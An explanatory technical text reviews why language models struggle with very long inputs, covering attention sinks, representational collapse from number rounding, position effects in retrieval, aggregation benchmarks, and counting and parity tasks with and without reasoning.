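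Heavy attention to the first token is a separate issue. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites Qiu and co-authors, who found that the first token in a 15-billion-parameter model received 46.7% of the attention on average and 83% in one layer. When no token is useful to a head, its weight must still go somewhere, usually to the opening marker, which is the same in every text. Barbero and colleagues argue that this pattern keeps a model from mixing its tokens too much. If so, a large weight on the first token may help preserve the differences between the others.

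### When two inputs become indistinguishable

Dilution becomes more serious when a model rounds its numbers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared pairs of inputs that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. They proved that the final vectors at the last position get arbitrarily close as the inputs get longer, if positional information fades with distance, and called this representational collapse. The two inputs must end in the same token, because skip connections would otherwise keep the vectors apart.

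Suppose a head averages evenly over a start marker with value 0 and k ones, so it returns k/(k + 1). For 50 ones this is 0.9804, and for 51 it is 0.9808. The 16-bit format bfloat16 has steps of 1/256 between ½ and 1, so both results round to 251/256. The results for 18 and 19 ones already round to the same value, 243/256.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues tested Gemma 7B for collapse by asking it how many 1s a string contained and comparing its last-layer vectors for strings that differed by one extra 1. When the strings contained only 1s, the difference had shrunk almost to the limit of the number format's precision by about 50 digits. With varied digits, it shrank more slowly. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

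Gemma uses rotary encodings, which do not strictly satisfy the theorem's assumption about fading. Barbero, Banino and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. In an untrained one-layer model, the vectors converged at similar input lengths with every positional encoding they tried.

They also gave Gemini 1.5 a string of 1s with a single 0 at the end and asked for the last digit. The model began to answer 1 when the string had about 300 digits. It did much better at reporting the first digit when the 0 came first. Dilution can explain why the model missed the final 0, and the causal mask can explain the advantage of the first digit. Decay with distance cannot explain the miss, because the final 0 was the digit closest to the answer.

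A hint that the digit was not necessarily a 1 helped a lot. But the correct answer was always 0, so the hint may just have made the model guess 0 more often.

In the counting tests, Gemini's errors grew rapidly with length, and its most common answer was 100. Collapse explains why a model might give the same count for two neighbouring lengths, but the frequent answers of 100 suggest that Gemini was also defaulting to familiar numbers.

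### Finding one fact

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) made position effects widely known. According to *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), the earlier study placed a document containing the answer at different positions among irrelevant documents. It also tested whether models could find the value for a given key in a long list. Accuracy was highest when the relevant text was near the beginning or end, and no model did equally well at all positions.

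The U shape is not universal. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with facts near the end. On long inputs, they often did better with facts in the middle than at the start, although bias from the causal mask alone would favor the start.

Newer models have nearly solved simple retrieval. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on inputs of 512,000 tokens, and all scored near the top on established recall tests.

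A language model can handle some tasks well even with a million tokens of input. Agentpedia reports results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test in which the model reads a long list of connections in a graph. Scores are out of 100 and penalise both missing and wrong answers. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at finding a node's direct parents, but 79.4 at a breadth-first search, which follows connections outwards step by step. Its search score at 256,000 tokens was 91.1. The model used its maximum thinking effort in these tests, according to jc-aiwiki's *claude fable 5 mythos 5*.

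Such results are compatible with the 1/n bound. The largest score gap measured in Gemma 2B was enough, in principle, to keep half of a head's weight on one token among a million. Retrieval tests therefore show that trained models can keep some heads sharp over the lengths they were built for, but not that these models would succeed at any length.

### Answers that depend on the whole input

Models repeatedly score lower in long-context tests on aggregation, where the answer combines information from many places. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 on basic retrieval but 57.72 on aggregation. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways, so it is more informative to look at how scores change with input length. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that aggregation scores fell faster with length than its other measures. Qwen3 Coder's aggregation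 accuracy dropped from 93.07% at 32,000 tokens to 60.70% at 200,000. At the longer length, it still scored 81.71% on questions about facts in the documents.

Another model in the same study, GLM 4.6, scored 93.26% at 32,000 tokens, 85.81% at 128,000 and 37.65% at 200,000. If attention scores stay fixed, going from 128,000 to 200,000 tokens reduces an attention weight by a factor of at most about 1.6. Dilution alone would probably cause a more gradual decline, so the model may have become unreliable at this length for some other reason.

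Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models a list of words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a short run of words that met certain conditions. Most models were much less accurate when asked for all such runs instead of any one, even though only one existed in both cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved. Both questions used the same kind of input, with the same length and distance, so the loss must come from how the models search or decide when to stop.

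Yen and colleagues also tested tasks in which every step changes a state. In one, the model follows balls under cups as the cups swap places. With two cups and one ball, this would be PARITY, because each swap moves the ball to the other cup. At 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better than naive guessing strategies on this task and two similar ones.

The models could reason in these tests, but they were told not to rely on code, and thinking models had only 16,000 extra tokens for reasoning, or about one for every 32 tokens of input. That is far too few to write down each swap. One Qwen model listed the swaps one by one until it ran out of space. On shorter inputs of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, raising the allowance from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes helped, but raising it to 32,000 did not help further. Even the largest allowance was much shorter than the input, so the tests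 do not measure how well the models would do if they could write down every swap.

### Counting and parity, with and without reasoning

Models can fail on much shorter inputs if they have to answer directly. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) switched off reasoning in GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and also tested GPT-4o mini, which has no reasoning mode. Each model saw three solved examples before the question. A task counted as solved if at least one model got 90% of the way from chance to perfect accuracy at 128 symbols. No model did so on PARITY, MAJORITY or INDEX (reporting the symbol at a given position). The models did succeed at two tasks that a single symbol or list entry can settle: checking whether all the bits were 1, and checking whether a list contained a particular connection between two nodes of a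 graph.

With medium reasoning effort, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at 128 symbols, including PARITY. The exceptions included binary addition, where some responses ran out of space, and bracket tasks with an unusual answer format.

Smaller models benefit less from reasoning unless they learn a suitable procedure, which can be short. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B answered 49.6% of parity questions correctly without reasoning and 76.5% with reasoning that averaged 10,550 characters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning for such tasks reached 98.3% with only 1,699 characters of reasoning.

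When Amiri and colleagues tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on parity with strings of 10 to 70 bits, it copied every bit, counted the 1s and checked whether the count was even. This takes a number of steps proportional to the string's length, as their lower bound for hard attention requires. Copying may also help by splitting bits that shared a token into separate tokens.

A program can also do the counting. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) attached a small counter to language models without changing the models' parameters. As the model reads, a separate component identifies each relevant record, and the counter estimates how many different ones have appeared. The counter needs only 2 kilobytes, however long the input is. This raised accuracy by 63.2 percentage points for a Qwen model and 56.3 for a Gemma model,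 compared with answering directly from the full text. The models could evidently use a total once they had it, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in counting.

### Other causes of the failures

PARITY fits the theory best. Because PARITY is highly sensitive, the theory predicts that models will fail when they answer directly and do better when they write out steps, and both happen. Altabaa and colleagues found the same obstacle in small transformers trained from scratch. Even on eight-bit strings, models trained on 65,536 examples got only 49.7% to 59.1% of those examples right. There are only 256 eight-bit strings, so the task was small enough to memorise. Hahn and Rofin's models did learn PARITY at such lengths, so the training set-up must matter too.

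MAJORITY and INDEX fit this explanation less well. Small transformers with four layers learned both tasks at up to 256 symbols, while the far larger language models failed at 128. So soft attention can do these tasks, and training can find a solution. The language models must fail for some other reason, such as what they learned from their training data. For INDEX, they have to work out which symbol is, say, number 87 in the list, whereas the small transformers had a separate token for every position and thousands of examples to learn what each one meant.

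Altabaa and colleagues also compared the language models' results with the predictions of seven theories of what transformers can do. The best theory's predictions were correct for 12 of the 17 tasks it covered. Its correct predictions of failure are weak evidence for it, because the models solved only two of those tasks, and predicting failure on every task would have been correct for 15.

Tokenisation is another possible cause, since it may merge several digits into one token. It can make counting harder, but it can also delay representational collapse by breaking up a run of identical tokens. Altabaa and colleagues put spaces between the bits, so merged tokens are unlikely to explain their results.

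Limited number precision is harder to rule out as a cause. Gemma's vectors nearly coincided when digits repeated, but stayed apart for longer when the digits varied. Running the same trained model with more bits per number could test the effect of rounding. More bits hardly helped in Brösamle and Eckstein's Sudoku experiments, but Sudoku does not require counting over a long input.
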